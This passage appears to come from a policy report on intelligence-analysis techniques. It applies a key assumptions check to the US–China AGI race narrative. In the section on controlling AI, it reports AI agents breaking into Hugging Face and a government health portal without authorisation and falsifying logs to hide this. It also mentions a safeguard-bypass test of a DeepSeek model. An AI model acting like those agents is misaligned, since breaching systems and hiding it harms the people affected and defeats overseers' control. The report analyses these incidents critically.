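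An analyst could ask the same question about a source, for example, whether she would have trusted a defector on the same credentials if he had said that Iraq had no weapons. The experiment measured even-handedness, and there was no correct answer to score the students against. But a similar change in wording has improved accuracy. According to Dhami and colleagues, Williams and Mandel found in 2007 that people gave more accurate and more coherent probabilities when the question named both possibilities, as in "How likely is it that the army will stay loyal rather than rebel?"

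The second is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for testing plans. Team members imagine that their plan has failed, and each writes down why. It resembles "What If?" analysis, except that the team always explains the failure of its own plan.

Supporters of the premortem often claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Klein wrote this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But the researchers found only that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. They did not test whether the reasons were correct. A longer list may well include a danger that the planners had missed, but it may also include more false alarms.

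Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking people to evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did, such as listing its disadvantages. This is useful if planners are overconfident, as they often are. But nobody carried out the plan, so the researchers could not tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. If Chang and colleagues are right, a premortem is better suited to overconfident planners than to intelligence analysts who are already too cautious.

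### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An agency can also correct analysts' answers with arithmetic, without changing their methods. In the tribes experiment, most people's four probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. If someone answers 20, 30, 40 and 30, which makes 120, subtracting 5 from each brings the total to 100. Mandel and colleagues corrected all 50 analysts' answers this way and then averaged them.

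| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| Analysts' original answers | 23 points |
| After correcting the totals | 15 points |
| After also averaging all 50 analysts | 9 points |

The error fell by 61 per cent, far more than any structured technique has achieved in these experiments, but it started very high. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have had an error of about 13 points, lower than the typical analyst's even after the first correction. Averaging random numbers also greatly reduced their error, because averaging moves every answer towards the middle. The analysts' average still contained real information, since its ranking of the tribes improved as the researchers included more people, while the ranking from random numbers did not. Most of the reduction came from combining only two or three analysts, so even a small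 office could use the method.

The correction works only when analysts give numbers for a complete set of possibilities. It can't supply a possibility that everyone left out.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are the best-developed way to score accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of several hundred political and economic events. Each question had a deadline and an answer no one could reasonably dispute.

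The organisers used the Brier score. In its simplest form this is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Exaggerating to sound decisive or hedging to avoid blame worsens it.

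Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues ran the winning team and used the tournament for experiments. They randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in probability, which improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. The training included looking for base rates, the step that most ACH users in the tribes experiment missed. Putting forecasters into teams also improved accuracy.

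A tournament also solves the problem of small samples. If a technique raised the share of correct answers from 33 to 43 per cent, an experiment with one question would need about 370 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and few agencies could spare that many. A tournament needs far fewer people because each person answers dozens of questions. An agency could give half its teams a key assumptions check and, after a year, compare their scores with those of the other teams.

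The scores are much less useful for judging warnings of rare disasters. If a country suffers two surprise attacks in 50 years, an analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 0 per cent every week will have an average score of 0.00077. An analyst who says 1 per cent every week will score 0.00085, which is slightly worse. An agency that relied on the score alone would prefer the analyst who always ruled out an attack.

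## A key assumptions check of the US–China AGI race

According to the AGI race narrative, the United States must build AGI as fast as it can, or China will get there first and dominate. A key assumptions check can show how much evidence supports each premise of this judgment. Nobody can score the judgment the way a tournament scores forecasts, because there is only one such race and it isn't over.

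President Donald Trump made a similar argument in Ireland on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the AI industry should slow down. When a reporter asked Trump about slowing down, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought winning would help with the technology's risks.

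AI companies made the argument earlier. OpenAI told the administration that the right policies would help American-led AI "prevail over [Chinese Communist Party]-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls it "essential that the US and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments" and expects AI that can transform economies and armies to exist by 2028.

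These people disagree about what winning means. Trump talks about AI in general, which he calls "super intelligence". One of his advisers, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent, and another, David Sacks, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. The judgment being tested therefore goes further than some of its supporters' views, so showing that one of its premises is false would not refute everyone who wants the United States to lead.

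### Premise 1: China's leaders are pursuing AGI

The best evidence for this premise is recent. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government pledged to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", according to the translation used in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. In 2017, readers could safely take the same Chinese term to mean general-purpose AI, but Qian thinks they no longer can, because the new plan treats general-purpose models separately. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor with his own theory of AGI, briefed Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo.

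Chinese companies are more open about the aim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is betting on three routes to AGI, and the heads of Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba have described their own routes. Some of this may be salesmanship, since Z.ai's chief executive gave his account shortly before the company went public. But a state-backed laboratory, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, reported in September 2025 that its system fed its own experience back into training and had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days.

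Several China specialists doubt that the country's leaders share this aim. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and services, not to achieve AGI. Their main programme for this, AI Plus, does not mention AGI, as Transformer points out, and the government has made no concerted move to pool computing power. Chan does compare one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to make chips without foreign suppliers.

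The premise is supported with caveats. China's leaders want researchers to explore AGI, and they allow companies to pursue it, but there is no public evidence that the leaders are trying to reach it first.

### Premise 2: China is close enough for a US slowdown to cost the lead

Estimates of the American lead differ widely. The shortest is in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies in China.

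| Who | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|
| Graylin | Two to three months, down from 12 to 14 |
| Chan | Several months or more |
| Anthropic | At least several months, and possibly 12 to 24 if Washington tightens its controls |
| Trump | "By a lot" |

Graylin's evidence includes an April 2026 ranking in which four of the six most-used models were Chinese. Usage is a poor measure of capability, because the Chinese models cost about a tenth as much. Comparisons of released models can also understate the American lead. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so most outsiders could not test it.

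Chinese companies have much less money and computing power than American ones. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. By April, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

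A slowdown would cost the lead only if China could use the time to catch up. Let *g* be the American lead in months, *s* the length of the slowdown in months, and *r* the speed of Chinese progress during it, where 1 is the normal pace. If American progress stops completely, the remaining lead is:

*g* − *rs*

At a Chinese pace of 1, a six-month pause would turn a three-month American lead into a three-month Chinese lead, but it would only cut a 12-month American lead to six months. The outcome also depends on how much Chinese laboratories learn from American models. Anthropic says they have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese laboratories would have nothing new to distil. If that halved the Chinese pace, the same six-month pause would turn a three-month American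 lead into a tie.

People on both sides make claims about the gap that weaken their own case. If Trump is right that the United States is far ahead, it has room to slow down. If Graylin is right that the gap is two or three months, a long American pause could easily erase that lead, although he doubts that the lead is worth much. Amodei's position is more consistent, because his company wants a large lead partly to give developers time to be careful.

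The premise is supported with caveats. It is probably true of a year-long pause but may be false of a month-long one, so anyone who relies on it should say how long a pause they mean.

### Premise 3: The first to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this premise in 2024. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI far beyond human ability would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The usual explanation is that AI would automate AI research, with each generation building a better one faster, so a small head start would grow into a large gap.

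How much a lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. People who expect gradual progress and people who expect explosive progress can therefore agree that the lead is three months and still disagree about whether it would be decisive.

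The leader must also put the capability to use. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten technologies with wide uses and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. One reader replied that Ding had hardly considered AI that improves itself, which could make past technologies a poor guide. Ding mentions this possibility but argues that organisations would still need time to adjust. For example, when OpenAI had AI write all the code for a product, its engineers spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor work.

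Graylin adds that approving a model for secret American military work can take over a year. According to reports he cites, American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. He also points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and that a short lead in AI would be decisive only if the leading country attacked before the lead ended. China could still retaliate.

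Mythos Preview is a small test of the premise that being first brings a decisive advantage. Anthropic says if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure. But Graylin says benchmarks soon showed a publicly available OpenAI model performing as well at cybersecurity. An advantage that lasts a few months can do great harm without being decisive, so this episode supports Anthropic's wish to be first more than the premise.

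The premise is unsupported because the main argument for it is about systems that do not exist yet. It could still be true, since the evidence against it comes from technologies that could not improve themselves.

### Premise 4: A lead can be kept despite theft, copying and open models

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could allow China to close the gap. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones, so governments can restrict them more easily than software. Chan thinks American export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term. Distillation can improve a model only so far.

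Over the past few years, though, Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind despite the controls, which Chan attributes to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. He also thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent before 2023.

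Software is harder to protect. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, and says that Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could become competitive unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. Open-weight models also spread advances in both directions between the US and China. The American company Cursor, for example, built a coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

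Washington is still trying to close the gaps, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

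The premise is unsupported at present. Anthropic argues that the United States could keep a long lead if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation, but neither has happened yet. The evidence that China is close behind despite the controls is also evidence that the United States cannot easily keep a lead.

### Premise 5: The winner can control what it builds

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nobody had authorised the agents' actions in either case.

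People found out about both incidents, and developers can learn from them, so they don't prove that people will be unable to control AGI. But the agents were less capable than AGI would be, and some were already trying to avoid detection. A developer that cannot keep today's agents within their authority has little basis for assuming it could control much more capable ones.

Supporters of the race answer that a comfortable lead makes control easier. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to skip safety tests and that Chinese laboratories are less careful. It cites a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This result is a reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but it doesn't show that American developers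 can control their own agents. In ChinAI, Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer.

Trump has become a little more cautious. In October he told a rally that AI could become "too super" and that "you have to keep an eye on it", as quoted in 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. In September he and the heads of large technology companies signed an agreement on internal monitoring and independent audits. The monitoring and audits may help, but signing an agreement is not evidence that they work.

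The premise that someone can control the first AGI is unsupported, and the judgment would be weakened more by its being false than by any other premise being false. If nobody can control the first AGI, neither country gains dominance by building it first.

### Premise 6: China would not reciprocate restraint

The evidence on this premise has changed most in recent months. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. It called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government published almost the same commitments but called the talks the China–U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation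 On AI*, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He thinks an agent that breaks into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger.

Three developments followed in November:

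- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet.
- Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.
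- At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session has taken place. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, but the chip rules have added to the tension, and China has threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the Shenzhen meeting as friendly but without a major breakthrough.

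None of these commitments requires either country to train less powerful models or to train them more slowly. They are evidence that Beijing will talk about AI risks, but not that it would match an American slowdown. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. After the September summit, Trump said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, as reported in Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. He may be right about China's motive, but if China would gain from a joint slowdown, it also has a reason to accept one.

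Graylin explains the disagreement with two models from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back alone 0. If *q* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 4*q* to the United States and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is greater than two-thirds. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better in a single round however much the United States trusted China.

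Inspections and a working incident channel could change the American decision in the stag hunt by raising *q*, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they could do so only if cheating also carried a penalty. Graylin thinks commercial AI is closer to a repeated stag hunt and national security to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In repeated games each side can punish the other for cheating, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

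The premise is unsupported because nobody has tested it. The United States has not offered to limit training if China does the same, so China has had no such offer to accept or refuse.

### Ratings and indicators

| Premise | Rating | Indicator that would change the rating | Could evidence settle it by the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's leaders are pursuing AGI | Supported with caveats | Beijing assigns chips or money to named laboratories to train their most capable models | Mostly, unless the programme is secret |
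| China is close enough for a US slowdown to cost the lead | Supported with caveats | Independent tests put the gap above 12 months for two generations of models in a row | Yes, for a slowdown of a stated length |
| The first to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage | Unsupported | One country keeps a major AI capability to itself for over a year and its rivals cannot defend against it | No |
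| A lead can be kept | Unsupported | The measured gap grows steadily for a year after the chip rules of November 2026 | Partly |
| The winner can control what it builds | Unsupported | For a year, outside evaluators with full access find no agents exceeding their authority | Only for the systems they test |
| China would not reciprocate restraint | Unsupported | Beijing refuses a specific offer of equal limits that both sides can verify | Yes, if someone makes the offer |

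The case for building AGI as fast as possible depends mainly on the assumptions that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage and could control the AGI. These are the most urgent claims and the hardest to settle, because tests on weaker systems can provide only limited evidence about either. Claims about China are easier to check, since tests can measure the gap between Chinese and American models every few months, and budgets and chip purchases will show much of what Beijing is doing.

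A government can therefore reasonably wait for the indicators to provide better evidence about Chinese aims. But it cannot wait for proof that the first AGI would give a decisive advantage, so it needs a plan that would still be tolerable if that premise turned out to be false. Better security at the laboratories is one example, because stolen models are a danger either way.

### Which premises the policy needs

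The numbers below illustrate the product rule and are not estimates of the real probabilities. The two columns are for an imaginary believer in the race and an imaginary doubter, who both rate each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders are pursuing AGI | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| China is close enough | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 0.70 | 0.20 |
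| A lead can be kept | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The winner keeps control | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| China would not reciprocate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All six | 0.17 | 0.004 |

The believer thinks each premise is more likely true than false, but gives only about a one in six chance that all of them are true. That doesn't refute the policy, because it could still be justified if some of them are false.

The argument could do without the premise about the aims of China's leaders, because the policy depends only on the possibility that somebody in China could build AGI first. If a Chinese company did so without a national plan, the government could still take control of it. Graylin, who stresses how fiercely Chinese companies compete with one another, accepts that the state can direct them when it sees critical national interests at stake. Dropping the premise raises the believer's figure from 0.17 to 0.22.

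The policy could also rest on a weaker premise than decisive advantage, that being first brings a substantial benefit. If the believer rates that at 0.95, the figure rises to 0.29. But a substantial benefit, while a reason to stay ahead, protect models from theft and control chips, is a much weaker reason to accept serious risks for speed. Anthropic's paper, which denies that there is a finish line, fits this weaker version better than the judgment under test.

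The premise that the race is close is harder to give up, because if China were years behind, the United States could slow down and still build AGI first. The policy also depends on a lasting lead. If Chinese laboratories can copy each American advance within weeks, racing mostly speeds up both countries. The winner also gains nothing it can use if it cannot control its AGI. Finally, if China would accept and keep to equal limits, the United States would have an alternative to racing that avoids most of the danger.

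Two pairs of premises are also in tension. Copying makes it more likely that China is close and less likely that anyone can keep a lead. Very fast progress makes a decisive advantage more likely but leaves the winner less time to discover that its system is out of control. Multiplying ratings made separately would therefore overstate the probability that all six premises are true.

A believer could reply that even a 17 per cent chance of Chinese domination justifies great effort. This is a reasonable argument for insurance, but hurrying has a cost as well. Let *P* be the probability that all six premises are true, *D* the harm of Chinese domination, *C* the harm of losing control of AI, and *h* the amount by which hurrying raises the probability of losing control. If hurrying prevents domination whenever the premises hold and brings no other benefit, it is worthwhile only when:

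*PD* > *hC*

If domination by China and losing control are equally bad, the believer should accept the hurry only if it adds less than 17 percentage points to the risk of losing control, and the doubter only if it adds less than 0.4 points. Someone who thinks one harm is much worse than the other should change the limit in proportion. Neither person can use the formula without an estimate of *h*, which arguments for speed rarely include.

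### The opposite judgment: China is not racing

People who doubt that the US and China are racing to AGI also rely on assumptions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made one of the clearest cases for this view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They argued that most influential advisers in Beijing did not think AGI was imminent, that China's leaders had not made it a national priority, and that there was no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. Chan reaches a similar conclusion in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, where he describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world.

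| Premise | What supports it | What weakens it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents show what the leaders want | AI Plus and most other plans are about using AI in the economy | Researchers present AGI work in whatever terms the state favours | Supported with caveats |
| There is no large secret programme | Chips are scarce, and Beijing has limited imports of some good ones | Outsiders cannot see classified spending | Supported with caveats |
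| The evidence is still current | Deployment remained the priority in 2026 | The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 now mentions AGI | Supported with caveats |
| Companies' own aims matter little | They have far less money than American rivals | The state could back them later | Unsupported |

The reliance on documents is the main weakness. Qian warns against judging how hard China is pushing by whether official papers mention AGI. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Many people in Silicon Valley would see this as a step towards AI that improves itself, although the company did not describe it that way. An analyst who searches only for the term "AGI" would miss the claim.

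Chip purchases are better evidence. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them. Nvidia had sold none there by spring 2026, according to the US commerce secretary, whom Graylin cites. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let companies buy as many as they could. But a government that expected a long contest might accept slower progress now to build up its own chipmakers, so the lack of sales is stronger evidence against a sprint than against a long-term ambition to reach AGI.

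A secret programme remains possible. It would need many chips, engineers and a great deal of electricity, all of which leave traces, but outsiders might mistake those traces for ordinary commercial growth. Graylin concedes that policymakers may have intelligence the public does not. Officials with such intelligence should check this premise themselves, and doubters outside government should be less confident about it than about published plans.

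Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote their article six months before the Five-Year Plan. Their claim that AGI was not a national priority still seems right, since the plan's summary leaves it out, but anyone who cites the article today should add the newer wording. Qian also describes supporters of AGI gaining influence at the top. A judgment about Chinese aims could be outdated within a year, so whoever makes it should set a date to recheck it.

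Some doubters go further and say that China is winning a different race, to put AI to use. The evidence for this is mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, compares three surveys:

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
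| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China leads in the first survey, China and the United States are level in the second, and the United States leads in the third. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a change over time. China does have more than five times as many factory robots as the United States. But a country can adopt AI and also try to build more capable models, so even a clear Chinese lead in adoption would not show that China had no interest in AGI.

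The product rule applies here too. Suppose someone who doubts that China is racing assigns a probability of 0.8 that public documents are reliable, 0.85 that there is no secret programme, 0.9 that the evidence is current and 0.7 that companies' aims matter little. These figures are again illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier premises are true. The probability that all four are true is about 0.43. China might still not be racing if one of the premises were false, but a doubter who feels sure of that conclusion has probably not multiplied the probabilities.

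Both judgments could be false, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, Chinese companies might reach AGI with little direction from the state, or China might race and find that being first brings no lasting advantage.

Doubters who want the United States to slow down must also assume that China, even if it isn't racing now, would not start if it saw a chance to overtake. Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, but he feared what it might do if it changed its mind after falling behind. China's current plans cannot show how it would react to an American slowdown. Doubters could support a limited, verifiable offer of equal restraint, which would provide some evidence and also test the believers' claim that China would refuse.

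## Running such checks inside governments and AI laboratories

A minister or chief executive can ignore a list of rated premises as easily as any other memo. An organisation that wants a check of the race narrative to influence decisions has to settle beforehand what triggers the check, who runs it, what information the reviewers may see, who must respond to their findings, and how the reviewers are protected.

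| Part | Option | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A senior official decides | It avoids pointless checks | The official may share the premise |
| Trigger | Set events, such as a large budget request | It works even when nobody has doubts | Staff can word a request to avoid it |
| Trigger | Random draw | It allows a comparison with unchecked judgments | It will miss some important ones |
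| Who runs it | A permanent unit | It builds up skill and a track record | Readers may learn to discount it |
| Who runs it | A temporary panel of believers and doubters | Real disagreement improved decisions in experiments | Members need time to learn the evidence |
| Access | Published evidence only | Anyone can repeat the check | It cannot test claims that rest on secrets |
| Access | Everything the original authors had | Critics can test the facts as well as the logic | It requires clearances or confidentiality agreements |
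| Answer | The decision-maker replies in writing by a set date | It leaves a record of what the leader decided and why | The reply may be empty |
| Protection | A complaints channel | Most agencies already have one | It usually helps only after the damage |
| Protection | A fixed term, with written reasons for removal | It makes retaliation harder | It also makes a poor critic harder to remove |

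### Triggers and membership

Requiring a check whenever a set event occurs removes the discretion that weakened General Wilson's 1975 plan for appointing devil's advocates. For the AI race narrative, suitable events include a budget request that cites a Chinese lead, a new joint assessment of Chinese AI, and a proposal to relax a safety rule because of a rival.

A random draw of judgments to check is worth adding. Suppose an agency makes 40 major judgments a year and checks ten at random. If three of the 40 depend on the same false premise, the chance of checking at least one of those three is about 59 per cent. The agency also has 30 comparable unchecked judgments, so it can later find out whether the checked ones were more accurate.

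People who believe in the race will object to the delay. A key assumptions check takes only an hour or two, so the objection applies mainly to counter-reports, which take weeks. Suppose waiting for a counter-report delays progress by 14 days, while a plan based on a false premise would waste a year. If each lost day does equal harm, the wait is worthwhile when the counter-report has more than about a 4 per cent chance (14 divided by 365) of preventing that mistake. When a decision is easy to reverse, officials can go ahead while the check is still running.

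Stopping one faction from capturing the panel is harder, because people who know enough about AI and China often have a stake in the answer. Transformer reports some of these interests. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission on AI that included many industry insiders and in 2021 called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded two research centres that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on China. Several of Trump's AI appointees have ties to technology investors. Transformer, which argues that the race story is overstated, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

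A panel with no conflicts of interest may be impossible to find. A more realistic approach is to have members declare their funding and employers, and to choose equal numbers of people who expect a race and people who doubt there will be one.

### Access and replies

Governments can meet the objection about secrecy by giving a few outsiders security clearances, as the US government did for Team B, and laboratories can use confidentiality agreements. Either can then publish the list of premises and their ratings without the evidence. Readers would learn, for example, that officials consider a premise unsupported, without learning what any spy or engineer had told them.

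Leaders may also say that they already have the doubts in writing. Often they do, which is why a reply matters more than another paper. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council sent the White House the US agencies' joint assessment that Venezuela's government did not control Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Seventeen days later, President Trump declared the opposite in a proclamation, as Savage, Barnes and Haberman recount in the New York Times. A duty to reply would not have stopped him, but he or his staff would have had to say which part of the assessment they rejected.

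Israel's Control Department can send its papers beyond military intelligence but cannot demand an answer. A useful rule would have the decision-maker respond to each weak premise in one of four ways: change the plan, prepare for the premise to be wrong, order specific evidence by a set date, or go ahead and explain why.

This also makes it harder to run a check just for show, because an outsider can compare the plan before and after the check and count the changes. If ten checks in a row change nothing, the premises may all have been sound, but someone new should repeat one of the checks to find out.

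### Protection, and the dismissals of May 2025

The council's leaders lost their jobs three months after the first assessment. In March, after the New York Times disclosed its conclusion, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's acting head, Michael Collins, to "rethink" it. On 3 April Kent asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. Collins accepted some of Kent's edits, but the second version, dated 7 April, kept the main conclusion. Kent was happy with it and ordered its declassification. Gabbard's office released it on 5 May, and about a week later she dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

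Gabbard's office told AP that she dismissed them because they opposed Trump, and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. It gave no examples. Her officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, according to Colorado Politics (2025). Kent's defenders say he wanted the assessment to include more of what the agencies knew, and he wrote at the time that his request was not political.

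Critics think the administration punished the two for an unwelcome conclusion. *Senate Intel Vice Chairman on Trump Administration Attempt to Politicize Intelligence* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls Kent's intervention a "blatant attempt to politicize national security". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president's agenda.

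CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* accepts that Kent's first request may have been innocent. More than a month had passed, and he may have wanted the analysts to consider new interviews with detained migrants. His email of 3 April is stronger evidence of a political purpose, because he said whom he wanted to protect. But it doesn't show why Gabbard dismissed two people a month later. The timing fits the critics' account, but the complaints might support hers if they were well founded.

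The two officials were dismissed even though the second version followed good analytic practice. It set out a partial dissent by the FBI, explained in half a page how analysts had judged their sources, and named indicators that would change the conclusion. Himes's point about the effect on staff holds whatever Gabbard's motive was, because other analysts saw the dismissals but not the evidence for them.

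A protection rule should therefore not depend on proving a motive. It could require written reasons and supporting evidence for a removal, which an inspector general would see before it took effect. The ombudsman, inspectors general and congressional committees that CSIS lists can investigate pressure on analysts, but they may finish long after the analysts have left.

CSIS also distinguishes asking analysts to look again from pressing them for a particular answer. An agency's rules could allow policymakers to supply new evidence or ask new questions but not to specify the conclusion. Kent did some of both. He asked how any agency had reached its view, which was reasonable, but he also wanted a new assessment that reflected "basic common sense" within the week, when the council normally takes about a month.

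Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq suggested another safeguard, a chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee who is beyond influence and so probably in his last post. The committee agrees on Britain's main intelligence assessments. A chairman who expects no further promotion has less to lose by disagreeing, though he could still be removed.

### Government bodies that could do the work

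The National Intelligence Council would be the obvious place to check claims about China's aims and the size of the American lead. But by July 2026 it had lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. A US official told Lillis, Holmes and colleagues that it was "severely understaffed" (*Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, 2026).

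The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. The size of the cuts is disputed, and Lillis and colleagues note that many of the people supposedly fired returned to their home agencies. They also found broad agreement in both parties that the office had grown too large. Even a smaller office, however, needs China specialists to judge what China is doing.

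*Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) relays a November NBC News report that Jay Clayton, who became Director in July, had asked some former staff to return, and that the office had fewer than 1,000 employees.

*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton also took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October. This creates a conflict of interest, because the Director must by law make someone responsible for alternative analysis, but he now also helps set the policy that such analysis would test. The council could still write a good check, but someone other than Clayton should choose its authors and receive it first.

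| Body | Premises it could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
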